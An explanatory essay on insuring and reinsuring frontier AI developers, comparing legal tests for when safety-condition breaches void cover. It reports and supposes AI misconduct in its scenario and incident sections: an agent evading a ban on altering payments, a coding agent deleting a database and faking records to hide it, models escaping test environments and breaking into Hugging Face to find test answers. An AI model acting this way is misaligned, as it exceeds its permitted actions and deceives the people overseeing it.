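It is uncertain whether governments will agree to reinsure frontier AI. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a government backstop has the greatest capacity for extreme losses but the weakest near-term support, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to act together. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the objection that state support could keep profits private while the public bears the losses. Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whose argument CSIS discusses, think that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated and that a private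 market will develop as it did for cyberattacks.

### What the proposals leave open about a breach

Stetler's abstract mentions "adaptive eligibility criteria" for developers but not what happens if a developer stops meeting them. If a developer had to meet them only when it joined a scheme, a lapse in March might have no effect until renewal in December. Criteria that applied throughout the period of cover would work like warranties, and the scheme would need a rule about breaches.

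Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely on certificates showing that an AI system meets a recognised standard, and they describe a lapsed certificate as "a contractual hook for claims refusal". They do not say that the lapse must have affected the loss. Their reason is that an insurer can agree to cover a company faster if it knows it can refuse a claim later. Eighteenth-century underwriters used warranties for much the same purpose. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance and maintains one of the standards, so it has a commercial interest in insurers relying on certificates.

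The CSIS paper has no rule for unrelated breaches either, but it describes an Ohio bill that deals with a similar problem in liability law. Under the bill, courts would presume that a company was not liable for harms in a category of risk for which a licensed body had verified its AI system. Only clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, material misrepresentation to the verifier or concealment of material risks would defeat the presumption. A late report would not defeat it unless the developer was hiding something. The bill was still in committee in early August 2026, and it covers a company's liability, not its insurer's duty to pay.

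### Safety conditions that a policy could contain

Insurers would probably take many of their conditions from duties that developers already have or will soon have. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that the state's governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its core requirements are substantially the same as those in California and New York. A policy could include these five conditions:

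- Report serious incidents on time. Under the Illinois Act, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.
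- Protect the model weights. The Act requires developers to publish a safety framework, and one of its ten required topics is the security of weights. A policy could be more specific and require two-person control, so that no employee could copy the weights without a colleague's approval.
- Test models before release. The framework must also cover review before deployment. An insurer might name particular tests, such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.
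- Obtain an outside audit. Illinois will require one every year. A draft federal bill, which CSIS describes, would require one every six months.
- Follow the published framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the duty as one to "create, implement, publish, and annually update" the framework, so a developer must carry out what it has promised.

If audits were superficial, a developer could more easily argue that missing one made no difference. CSIS complains that Illinois does not license auditors. The state does bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring, so CSIS goes too far when it adds that Illinois sets no standards for auditors' independence.

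Breaking the Illinois Act would affect a developer's insurance only if the policy or the reinsurance made compliance a condition.

### Stolen weights and disabled hospitals

Suppose an intruder steals an engineer's login details and copies the weights of a developer's most capable model. A criminal gang removes the model's safeguards, runs the copy on its own computers and uses it to disable computer systems at 400 hospitals. Patients die, and the insured claims against the developer reach $20 billion. Investigators establish how the intruder got in.

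The developer's policy contains the five conditions above, and the government's reinsurance contains the same conditions with the same rule about breaches. Consider five possible lapses, one at a time:

- A different model, a coding agent, escaped from a test environment. The developer reported this after six weeks instead of 72 hours, and the theft happened in the fourth week.
- The developer released the stolen model without testing whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.
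- The developer had no two-person control, so the engineer's account could copy the weights alone.
- The annual outside audit had expired. It covered everything from security to staff training.
- The published framework required a safety committee to approve every release, but managers released the model without asking it. The committee decides what the public may do with a model and has no say over security.

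The table shows whether the insurer could refuse the claim. The Texas statute does not apply to liability insurance, so its column shows the result if an AI scheme adopted its test and the insurer had to prove the causal link. The New York column assumes that the policy covers all the developer's liability as one kind of loss.

| Lapse | Can the insurer refuse under the UK test? | Can it refuse under the Texas test? | Can it refuse under the New York test? |
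|---|---|---|---|
| Late report about another model | No | No | Probably not |
| Skipped biological-misuse test | No | No | Yes |
| No two-person control over weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expired general audit | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Departure from the published framework | Depends on how the court reads the condition | No | Yes |

The missing two-person control is the only lapse that defeats the claim under all three tests, because the intruder used a single account.

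The skipped biological test has no obvious connection with the theft of the weights. An insurer in the UK might argue that the model would have failed the test, which would have delayed the release and the publicity that attracted the thieves. A court would probably find this too remote. The New York insurer has a simpler argument, because skipping the test raised the risk of a biological disaster, which the policy also covers. It would lose that argument if the policy listed biological harm and cyberattacks as distinct kinds of loss.

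The outcome for the expired audit depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. A new audit might have revealed that one account could copy the weights, and the developer might then have fixed the problem. In the UK, the developer would have to rule out that possibility. Under the Texas test, the insurer would have to prove that a new audit would probably have led to a repair, which would be difficult if earlier audits had missed the same weakness.

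The outcome under the framework condition depends on whether UK courts follow Mrs Justice Dias's approach in *MOK v Argo* and consider the condition as a whole. If they do, the developer would lose, because the framework includes security measures and complying with all of it would reduce the risk of theft. If they looked only at the missing approval, the developer would win, because the committee had no say over security. A condition to follow a long framework therefore gives a UK insurer much more scope to refuse claims than five narrow conditions would.

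The insurer could also argue that a duty to follow the whole framework defines the risk as a whole and so falls outside section 11. The Singapore High Court was inclined to reject a similar argument in *OCBC v Argoglobal* but did not decide the point.

The late report has the least to do with the theft, but it may be the hardest lapse to excuse. If filing a report with a state agency has no effect on risk, neither the UK nor the Texas rule applies to the condition, and the insurer could rely on the breach to deny cover. The table assumes the developer could show that reporting reduces risk, for example because prompt reports help the agency warn other companies.

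Public reinsurance might not cover the hospital attack even if the developer had met every condition. CSIS wants Congress to cover a defined category of "foundation model failure". A scheme with that trigger could exclude the attack, because the developer's security failed but the stolen model worked as the criminals intended.

### An agent that damages a payment network

Now suppose that a payment company uses an autonomous agent, built on the same model, to clear a backlog of failed transactions, and that nobody has stolen the weights. The company has told the agent not to alter completed payments, but it finds a way around the restriction and rewrites millions of records. Wages and card payments stop in several countries for five days. Insured claims again reach $20 billion.

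Smaller failures of this kind have already happened. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a customer's working database after it was told to freeze all changes, then created about 4,000 fake records to hide the deletion. CSIS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found OpenAI and Anthropic models taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

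Changing the catastrophe changes the answers for three of the five lapses:

| Lapse | UK test: can the insurer refuse? | Texas test: can the insurer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Late report about another model | Changes from no to probably | Changes from no to probably not |
| No two-person control over weights | Changes from yes to no | Changes from yes to no |
| Departure from the published framework | Changes from disputed to yes | Changes from no to possibly |

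The late report now concerns a similar failure, an agent getting around its restrictions. If the developer had reported it within 72 hours, the agency might have warned customers or the developer might have tightened its controls. In the UK, that possibility is enough for the insurer to deny cover. Under the Texas test, the insurer would need evidence that somebody would probably have acted on the report within four weeks.

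Two-person control over the weights is irrelevant because the agent never copied them. The missing committee approval matters much more than before, because the committee might have restricted what agents could do without human permission. In the UK, the insurer would win whether the court considered the whole framework or only the missing approval. Under the Texas test, the insurer would have to show what the committee would probably have decided, and records of the committee's earlier decisions would help it do so.

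The biological test is still irrelevant, and the expired audit raises the same problem as before. The New York answers stay the same as long as the policy treats all liability as one kind of loss. If the policy listed theft of weights separately from failures by agents, the missing two-person control would no longer defeat the payment claim.

The payment failure would also produce a different group of claimants. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer similar terms. A payment company that had paid $30 million in fees over that period could recover at most that amount under the same terms. Shops, workers and others who had not signed the contract would therefore have to claim most of the $20 billion, if the law let them sue for lost money.

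### Who can prove what happened

In both examples, investigators know enough to tell whether the lapse caused the loss, but after a real AI catastrophe the developer would hold much of the evidence. Trout and colleagues want policies to require records of a model's inputs, outputs and use of other software. Without these records, they warn, an insurer may have to judge the failure from little more than the policyholder's own account.

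A dispute in July 2026 shows the problem from a victim's side. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with safeguards switched off when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. According to CSIS, Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions, and OpenAI had not agreed. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that might have entitled it to the log. An insurer could write a right to such logs into its policy, and a government could write one into its reinsurance.

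Access to the developer's logs would not always be enough. In the hospital attack, the gang runs the stolen model on its own computers, so the developer has no record of what the copy did. An agent may also have followed a malicious instruction on somebody else's web page, and Trout and colleagues point out that the page may since have changed or disappeared.

It may also be impossible to find out why a model acted as it did. Investigators can rerun a request, but the model may answer differently, and its written reasoning may be missing or incomplete. Researchers are developing methods to examine a model's internal calculations. Trout and colleagues doubt that investigators will soon be able to use these methods on real incidents, because researchers disagree about their reliability and developers would have to give outsiders extensive access to the model.

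Suppose the payment company's agent altered the records because of a tendency it acquired in training. To decide whether the missing committee approval mattered, a court would need to know whether the committee would have discovered the tendency. If nobody can identify the tendency even after the disaster, the insurer will struggle to prove that the committee would have found it, and the developer will struggle just as much to prove that the committee could not have.

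A single management failure can cause both the lapse and the loss. Managers who cut the security budget might miss the annual audit and also leave the weights poorly protected against theft. The missed audit would then be a sign of the problem but not a cause of the theft.

In an example with invented figures, 20 of 100 developers are badly run and 80 are well run. Ten of the badly run developers and four of the well-run ones let their audits lapse. A badly run developer has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a year and a well-run one has a 1% chance, whether or not its audit is current. The average chance of theft is then about 7% for the 14 developers with lapsed audits and 2% for the other 86. An insurer could sensibly charge more for a lapsed audit, although renewing it would not prevent any thefts in this example.

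Under the Texas test, the insurer in this example should have to pay. The developer should win in the UK too, but it would have to prove that an audit could not have reduced the risk of the theft. The insurer would reply that a good auditor might have noticed the shrinking security team and persuaded the managers to restore it. An insurer could avoid part of this dispute by making adequate security staffing a separate condition of cover, because understaffing could directly contribute to a theft.

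To win a negligence claim, the hospitals might have to prove that the developer's failure to introduce two-person control led to the attack. That would also prove the insurer's defence to the developer's claim, so the hospitals could win their case and lose the insurance money that would have paid them. If the law made developers liable without proof of carelessness, as Trout proposed, the hospitals would not have to prove the lapse, but the insurer could still investigate and prove it.

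Trout and colleagues warn that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and sharing their failures. The burden of proof in the insurance contract could reduce or reinforce this tendency. If the insurer has to prove that the breach caused the loss, a developer that finds damaging evidence has reason to keep quiet about it, both to avoid lawsuits and to keep its cover. If the developer has to prove that the breach didn't cause the loss, it needs a credible investigation to be paid.

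### When nobody finds the cause

The UK test becomes much harsher on the developer if the cause is unknown. Return to the hospital attack, but suppose the developer deleted its access logs after 30 days and discovered the theft only after three months. Investigators can think of four ways the thieves might have obtained the weights, and roughly estimate the chance of each:

- a flaw in a cloud supplier's software (50%)
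- an engineer's stolen login details (25%)
- a dishonest employee (15%)
- one of the developer's own AI agents, which got around a restriction and exposed the weights (10%)

The late report about the escaped agent could have mattered only in the last case. Suppose a prompt report would have led to tighter restrictions that prevented half of such thefts. The chance that the late report made a difference is then half of 10%, or 5%. An insurer that had to prove contribution would lose, but in the UK the developer would probably lose, because it cannot rule out that its own agent was responsible.

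A developer that cannot identify the cause of the theft keeps its cover only if, under every explanation the evidence leaves open, the breach made no difference to the chance of the theft. Each additional explanation gives the insurer another chance to connect the two.

The developer could reasonably reply that there is a 90% chance the thieves got in some other way, so a court could find on the balance of probabilities that no agent was involved. The court would then have to excuse the late report. But these percentages are rough estimates, and a judge might refuse to decide the case on them alone. If the judge concludes that the cause is unknown, the developer has failed to prove its case.

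Of the five lapses, only the skipped biological test would then clearly leave the claim intact in the UK, because it has no plausible connection with any of the four explanations. The missing committee approval would also leave it intact if the court looked only at that part of the framework. The insurer could probably refuse the claim over any of the other three lapses. The old English rule of strict compliance would let it refuse over any of the five, so section 11 would change little in practice.

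The Texas test would produce nearly the opposite result. The insurer could not prove that even the missing two-person control contributed to the theft. That control would not have stopped a theft through a flaw in the cloud supplier's software, and it might not have stopped every theft by the other routes, so the chance that its absence made a difference is below 50%. The insurer would have to pay despite all five lapses, including a serious one that may well have let the thieves in.

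The New York answers would stay the same, because they do not depend on how the thieves got in.

An insurer could require the developer to keep its access logs for a year. The UK rule would probably cover this condition, unlike a warehouse owner's promise to store service records off site, because access logs can help staff detect an intruder before the weights are stolen. But a developer that deleted the logs after 30 days would find it very hard to show that keeping them could not have reduced the risk. It would probably lose its cover for an unexplained theft, even if the longer records would have shown that it was not to blame.

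## Whether an unrelated lapse should void public reinsurance

Suppose the developer in the hospital attack had filed a late report about another model, and everyone agrees the lateness had nothing to do with the theft. The government has promised to bear $19 billion of the $20 billion loss. Strictly, voiding the reinsurance would cancel it for every loss, but the practical question is whether the government may refuse to pay for this one.

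The published proposals do not settle this question, so most arguments on both sides are inferences from what economists and lawyers have written about insurance and safety in general.

### Arguments for refusing to pay

One argument for refusing cover is that taxpayers accept a risk private insurers will not, and the developer agrees to take precautions in return. A developer that skips one has received the benefit without doing everything it agreed to.

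This shows that a developer should be penalized for a breach, but not that it should lose its claim. The nuclear and crop schemes also attach conditions to public money and enforce some of them with fines or the loss of a subsidy. A supporter of refusal could reply that a government may choose its own terms, like any party to a contract. But a public scheme exists largely to compensate third parties, and the 400 hospitals never agreed to those terms.

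A better argument against requiring a causal link is that the evidence to prove one could often be missing. When nobody could discover how the thieves got in, the Texas test excused all five lapses, including one that may well have helped them. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that cyber insurers do not always know which safeguards a company had in place when it was attacked. One reason is that the lawyers who oversee the investigation, whom the insurers themselves supply, sometimes do not want the facts recorded in case they come out in a lawsuit. An AI developer facing $20 billion of claims would have the same motive to leave the facts unrecorded.

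Lawmakers can deal with missing evidence by making the developer prove that its lapse was irrelevant to the loss. This could lead to long trials about cause. A rule that any breach ends the claim would be simpler, but the parties could still argue about whether there was a breach, as they did over the pipeline certificate in *MOK v Argo*. Missing evidence is therefore a good reason to shift the burden of proof, but a weak reason to ignore a known cause.

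An unrelated lapse may also be a sign of bad management. In the invented example of 100 developers, 10 of the 14 with lapsed audits were badly run, so a government might reasonably distrust all 14. But the other 10 badly run developers had up-to-date audits and would keep their cover.

Real safety conditions may be poor signals too. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, there is little agreement on how to make many AI systems safer, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. They fear that insurers will require symbolic safeguards that protect a company from lawsuits without preventing accidents. A weak signal would justify charging the developer a higher premium, which the government can adjust as it learns more, but it would hardly justify withholding $19 billion.

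The remaining argument is that fear of losing cover makes developers obey the conditions. *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, by the economist Shavell, supports part of this. Shavell notes that an insurer may be unable to check a policyholder's precautions in advance but able to check them after an accident. If its policy denies cover to anyone who took less care than the policy stipulates, the policyholder still has good reason to take every precaution worth its cost.

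Refusing cover is also cheap to administer. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue explain in a Cato Institute article, condensed from their 2012 paper *Outsourcing Regulation*, that an insurer can accept most application forms without checking them and investigate only the few customers who later make a claim. Their example concerns false answers on the form, not broken safety conditions, but the saving would be similar.

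Both points have limits. Shavell was describing policyholders that could pay for all the harm they caused, and many AI developers could not pay $20 billion. Ben-Shahar and Logue warn that insurers may act opportunistically, for example by asking vague questions so they can later find a false answer, but think courts can punish the worst offenders for bad faith.

A long list of safety conditions would create a similar opportunity even if nobody acted in bad faith. Suppose a developer must meet 100 conditions and has an independent 2% chance of being in breach of each one at any moment. It would then have an 87% chance of being in breach of at least one. If any breach defeated a claim, this fairly careful developer would be without cover most of the time. With five conditions, the chance of a breach would be about 10%.

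### Arguments for paying

The simplest argument for paying is that the lapse did not affect the loss. If the developer had filed its report on time, the thieves would still have taken the weights, and the government would have owed the same $19 billion.

One reply, based on Lord Mansfield's reasoning about convoys, is that a government that asked for prompt reports might not have reinsured a developer that files them late. But it would probably have charged the developer more instead of refusing cover. If the fair premium is $20 million a year and late reporters pay 10% more, the developer would owe an extra $2 million a year.

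Refusing cover also makes the penalty depend on luck. If 1,000 developers commit the same lapse and one then suffers an unrelated catastrophe, that developer loses its cover and the other 999 face no penalty. Accident law often works this way, and an economist could reply that deterrence depends on the average penalty.

However, the average does not reflect how serious the breach was. The developer would lose the same $19 billion of cover for filing a report late as for deliberately switching off its security system. After missing one deadline, it would have less reason to meet its other conditions, because its cover would already be at risk. Suspending cover until the developer fixed the breach would give it a reason to do so, but would not help anyone harmed in the meantime.

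Refusing to pay also largely hurts parties other than the developer. A developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so any further loss falls on the victims, or on the direct insurer if it must pay a claim that the government can refuse. A government could soften this by paying and then recovering the money from the developer, letting victims claim directly from the scheme, or using guaranty funds, which pay some claims against insolvent insurers.

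The argument about victims is weaker when the developer is rich. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which frontier developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which was valued at $300 billion in March 2025, because investors might provide the money or might rush to sell their shares and force the company into bankruptcy. These companies' finances change quickly, but a high valuation does not guarantee that a company can raise cash after a disaster.

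Opponents of guaranteed payment can point to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Trout expects moral hazard to be worst under national compensation funds such as the American oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. Careful and careless companies pay the same rate, so Trout considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

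Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance in general encourages safety only if companies expect to be liable for the harm they cause. A public scheme that paid every claim and required nothing of the developer would therefore be a poor one.

Higher premiums could supply the missing incentive. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who might cause much greater harm. Reducing the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points saves this person $100 on average without insurance, but $500 in premiums with $500,000 of cover. The insured person has more reason to be careful, but only if the insurer can observe the extra care and reduce the premium.

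AI insurers may be unable to set premiums that reflect how safe a developer is. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that cyber insurers mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, because their questionnaires do not show how well a company has installed its safeguards. Fining a developer requires less knowledge, since an inspector only has to check whether the developer met the condition, not estimate how much safer this made it. Somebody must still choose conditions that work, but the same is true if the government refuses claims instead.

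### What each penalty costs the developer

Some invented figures show how refusal and fines compare. A developer worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss. It breaks a safety condition for a year, which does not change that chance. If the loss occurs, the insurer and the government both refuse to pay.

As Shavell explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a company treats liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. The refusal would therefore cost this developer $10 billion, not $20 billion, and its expected cost is 0.1% of that, or $10 million a year. If the loss happens, the victims are still $10 billion short after taking everything the developer owns.

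Now suppose the government always pays but fines the developer $20 million if it discovers the breach, and has a 50% chance of discovering it that year. The expected cost is again $10 million. The developer has the same financial reason to comply, and the victims receive the full $20 billion.

The two penalties match only because of the figures chosen. The table changes one assumption at a time.

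| Assumption | Yearly cost of refusal to the developer | Yearly cost of the fine to the developer | Victims' shortfall after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $10 million | $10 million | $10 billion |
| The chance of the loss is 1% | $100 million | $10 million | $10 billion |
| The catastrophe cuts the developer's worth to $2 billion | $2 million | $10 million | $18 billion |
| The developer is worth $100 billion | $20 million | $10 million | None |
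| The chance of discovering the breach is 10% | $10 million | $2 million | $10 billion |
| The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will pay anyway | $5 million | $10 million | $10 billion, if the government does refuse |

The chance of discovery matters most for the fine. To keep the expected cost at $10 million, the government must divide $10 million by the chance of discovery, so a 10% chance requires a $100 million fine. Shavell uses the same formula for penalties in general and observes that governments often do not raise penalties enough.

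Current American law falls far short of allowing the $20 million fine. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, California's 2025 law on frontier AI limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is at most $500,000 a year, a twentieth of the cost of refusal. The draft federal bill that CSIS describes would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, so a breach lasting 20 days could bring the $20 million fine.

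Refusal has the advantage that investigators would look very hard for a breach after a $20 billion loss, but such losses would almost never happen. A developer that ignored a condition for ten years would have a 99% chance of causing no such loss, and so of never being refused cover. Inspectors with a 50% chance of finding the breach each year would have only a 0.1% chance of missing it ten years in a row.

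Either penalty could deter more, depending on attitudes to risk. Trout notes that startup founders tend to be optimistic and overconfident, so they may ignore a 0.1% chance of ruin but notice a 50% chance of a fine. Cautious directors might do the opposite. If they dreaded bankruptcy three times as much as its average cost suggests, they would treat refusal as a $30 million cost, and the fine would have to rise to $60 million to deter them equally.

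The example also assumes that the only alternative to refusing cover for an unrelated lapse is never refusing it for any lapse. A causal-link rule would keep part of the deterrent, because the developer would still lose cover when its breach caused the loss. Suppose the missing two-person control over model weights raises the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss from 0.1% to 0.14%. The lapse then adds $8 million a year of expected harm.

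If a court could identify exactly which losses the lapse caused, a causal-link rule would cost the developer 0.04% of its $10 billion in assets, or $4 million a year. That is half the added harm, because the developer's assets are half the size of the loss. A fine of $8 million with a 50% chance of discovery would make up the difference.

Refusing every claim would cost the developer 0.14% of $10 billion, or $14 million. That is more than the harm its lapse adds, so the developer might spend $12 million on a precaution worth $8 million. The excess penalty does little damage when compliance is cheap, as it is for filing a report.

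A government that always pays would also spend more than one that refuses. If it has a 0.1% chance each year of paying $19 billion, its promise costs taxpayers $19 million a year on average, and the fine brings back at most $10 million. A premium could cover the rest. Choosing between refusal and a fine therefore also means choosing whether the victims or the public should bear the part of the loss that the developer cannot.

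### Rules between refusing and forgiving

General insurance law suggests several compromises a government could make between refusing every claim and excusing every lapse. Nobody appears to have proposed them for public reinsurance of AI.

A causal test that puts the burden of proof on the developer would suit disputes in which the developer holds most of the evidence. The standard of proof matters as much as the burden. In the theft with four possible explanations, a 5% chance that the late report had mattered would probably defeat the developer under section 11 of the UK Act. The developer would have a good chance of winning if it only had to show that the lapse probably did not contribute, as in Iowa. But an honest developer that had kept every record could still lose if the thieves left no trace.

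Another compromise is a short list of core conditions whose breach would void cover, whatever caused the loss. Developers would know which breaches could void their cover, and investigators would have fewer old lapses to search for. The list would be hard to choose because there is little evidence about which safeguards work. It could also draw effort away from other safeguards.

Weil and Arnold similarly criticize laws that would protect AI companies from lawsuits if they complied with light requirements such as outside evaluations. Companies would then have much less reason to take precautions the law does not expressly require.

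Record-keeping is a strong candidate for the list of duties whose breach voids cover without a causal link to the loss. A causal test needs evidence such as access logs, so it cannot work if a developer can destroy those logs and keep its cover.

Reducing payment in proportion to fault, as Germany does, would avoid an all-or-nothing result. But if the government cut its $19 billion payment by a quarter, the victims and the insurer would bear a penalty meant for the developer. The insurer in the earlier example would have $20.25 billion to meet $24 billion of claims, or 84 cents for each dollar it owed. It would be better to pay the claims in full and make the developer bear a larger share of the loss.

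A rule could also excuse unrelated lapses unless the developer broke the condition deliberately or concealed the breach. The Ohio liability bill, which has similar exceptions, is the closest precedent in AI legislation.

Shavell gives an economic reason to treat deliberate breaches more harshly. He expects insurers to exclude harm that results from, for example, a company's considered decision to ignore a safety regulation. The exclusion creates no risk for a company that can obey the regulation, and covering such decisions would raise the premium by more than the cost of obeying.

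Concealment deserves a heavier penalty because it lowers the chance that inspectors find the breach, and an ordinary fine then loses most of its effect. But a rule based on concealment may lead managers to avoid finding out about lapses. And if the penalty is refusing cover, the victims still lose their compensation.

The government could also pay out first and penalise the developer afterwards. The developer would still have assets to pay the penalty, because the scheme would have compensated the victims. If the penalty could be as large as the developer's entire worth, it would deter as much as refusing cover does, and the victims would still be fully paid.

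The value of voiding cover as a penalty depends on whether the government would do it. Trout discusses the possibility that a government would help a critical industry recover from a disaster, for example with favourable loans or contracts. Such a government might be reluctant to void cover if doing so would bankrupt a leading developer.

A large penalty after a catastrophe also does little to prevent an even larger one, since the developer has no more money to lose once the damage is enough to bankrupt it. Gabriel Weil makes this point about ordinary damages in Noema magazine. His solution is punitive damages, which are payments beyond what compensates the victim. Fines for individual breaches would also work before any catastrophe, and they do not require a lawsuit.

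### A model clause

A government could combine payment first, fines and a causal test with the burden on the developer. A clause for the reinsurance contract, repeated in the developer's own policy, might read:

1. The insurer and the government will pay every insured claim in full, up to their limits, even if the developer has broken a safety condition.
2. The developer must pay a fine of up to $1 million for each day on which it breaks a safety condition, whether or not a loss occurs.
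3. If the developer was breaking a safety condition when an insured loss occurred, it must also pay a penalty of 10% of its net worth immediately before the loss. It need not pay this penalty if it proves that the breach probably did not contribute to the loss.
4. The developer cannot use the exception in paragraph 3 if it failed to keep the records that the policy requires, or if a senior manager knew of the breach and did not report it to the government within 14 days.
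5. The insurer and the government will share the penalty in proportion to what each has paid. The developer may not insure against the fine or the penalty.

Paragraph 1 prevents the insurer and the government from applying different tests to the same lapse. The reporting period in paragraph 4 lets managers avoid the harsher treatment by admitting a mistake. The ban on insurance in paragraph 5 is necessary because a developer could otherwise pass both penalties to another insurer. Many American courts and legislatures already restrict insurance against punitive damages for a similar reason.

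For a developer worth $10 billion, the penalty in paragraph 3 would be $1 billion. If the insurer bore $1 billion of the $20 billion loss, it would receive $50 million of the penalty and the government $950 million. The penalty alone would be a weak deterrent, because in the two-person control example it would cost the developer only about $400,000 a year on average. The daily fines would have to provide most of the deterrence.

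That makes the clause unsuitable for a government without enough inspectors. If nobody checked the developer until after a disaster, guaranteed payment would produce the moral hazard that Trout expects from compensation funds. A causal-link rule under which the developer could still lose its cover would then give it more reason to be careful, but victims could go unpaid if the cover were lost.

The table applies paragraphs 3 and 4 to the five lapses. It assumes that the developer kept its records and that senior managers knew about only one lapse, the release without the safety committee's approval, which they did not report. In every case, the victims receive the full $20 billion.

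| Lapse | Does the developer pay the $1 billion penalty after the hospital attack? | Does it pay the penalty after the payment failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Late report about another model | No | Yes, unless it proves that an earlier report would probably have made no difference |
| Skipped biological-misuse test | No | No |
| No two-person control over weights | Yes | No |
| Expired general audit | Yes, unless it proves that a new audit would probably have made no difference | Yes, unless it proves that a new audit would probably have made no difference |
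| Release without the committee's approval | Yes, because managers did not report it | Yes, because managers did not report it |

The developer could meet its burden of proof on the audit by showing that earlier audits had missed the same weakness. On the late report, it could show that the agency had acted slowly on similar reports from other developers. A mistake by the court on either question would move $1 billion between the developer and the scheme, but would not affect what the hospitals or shops receive.

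The developer pays a penalty for the release without approval even after the hospital attack, although the two were unconnected. This is the only case in the table where an unrelated lapse costs the developer more than the daily fine. If the managers had reported the release within 14 days, the developer could have avoided the penalty by showing that the committee had no authority over security.

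In the version of the theft where the developer deleted its access logs after 30 days, nobody found out how the thieves got in. If the policy required it to keep the logs for a year, the developer would lose the exception and owe $1 billion, even if its only other lapse was the late report. Under the UK test it would probably have lost all its cover, and under the Texas test it would have kept its cover and paid nothing.
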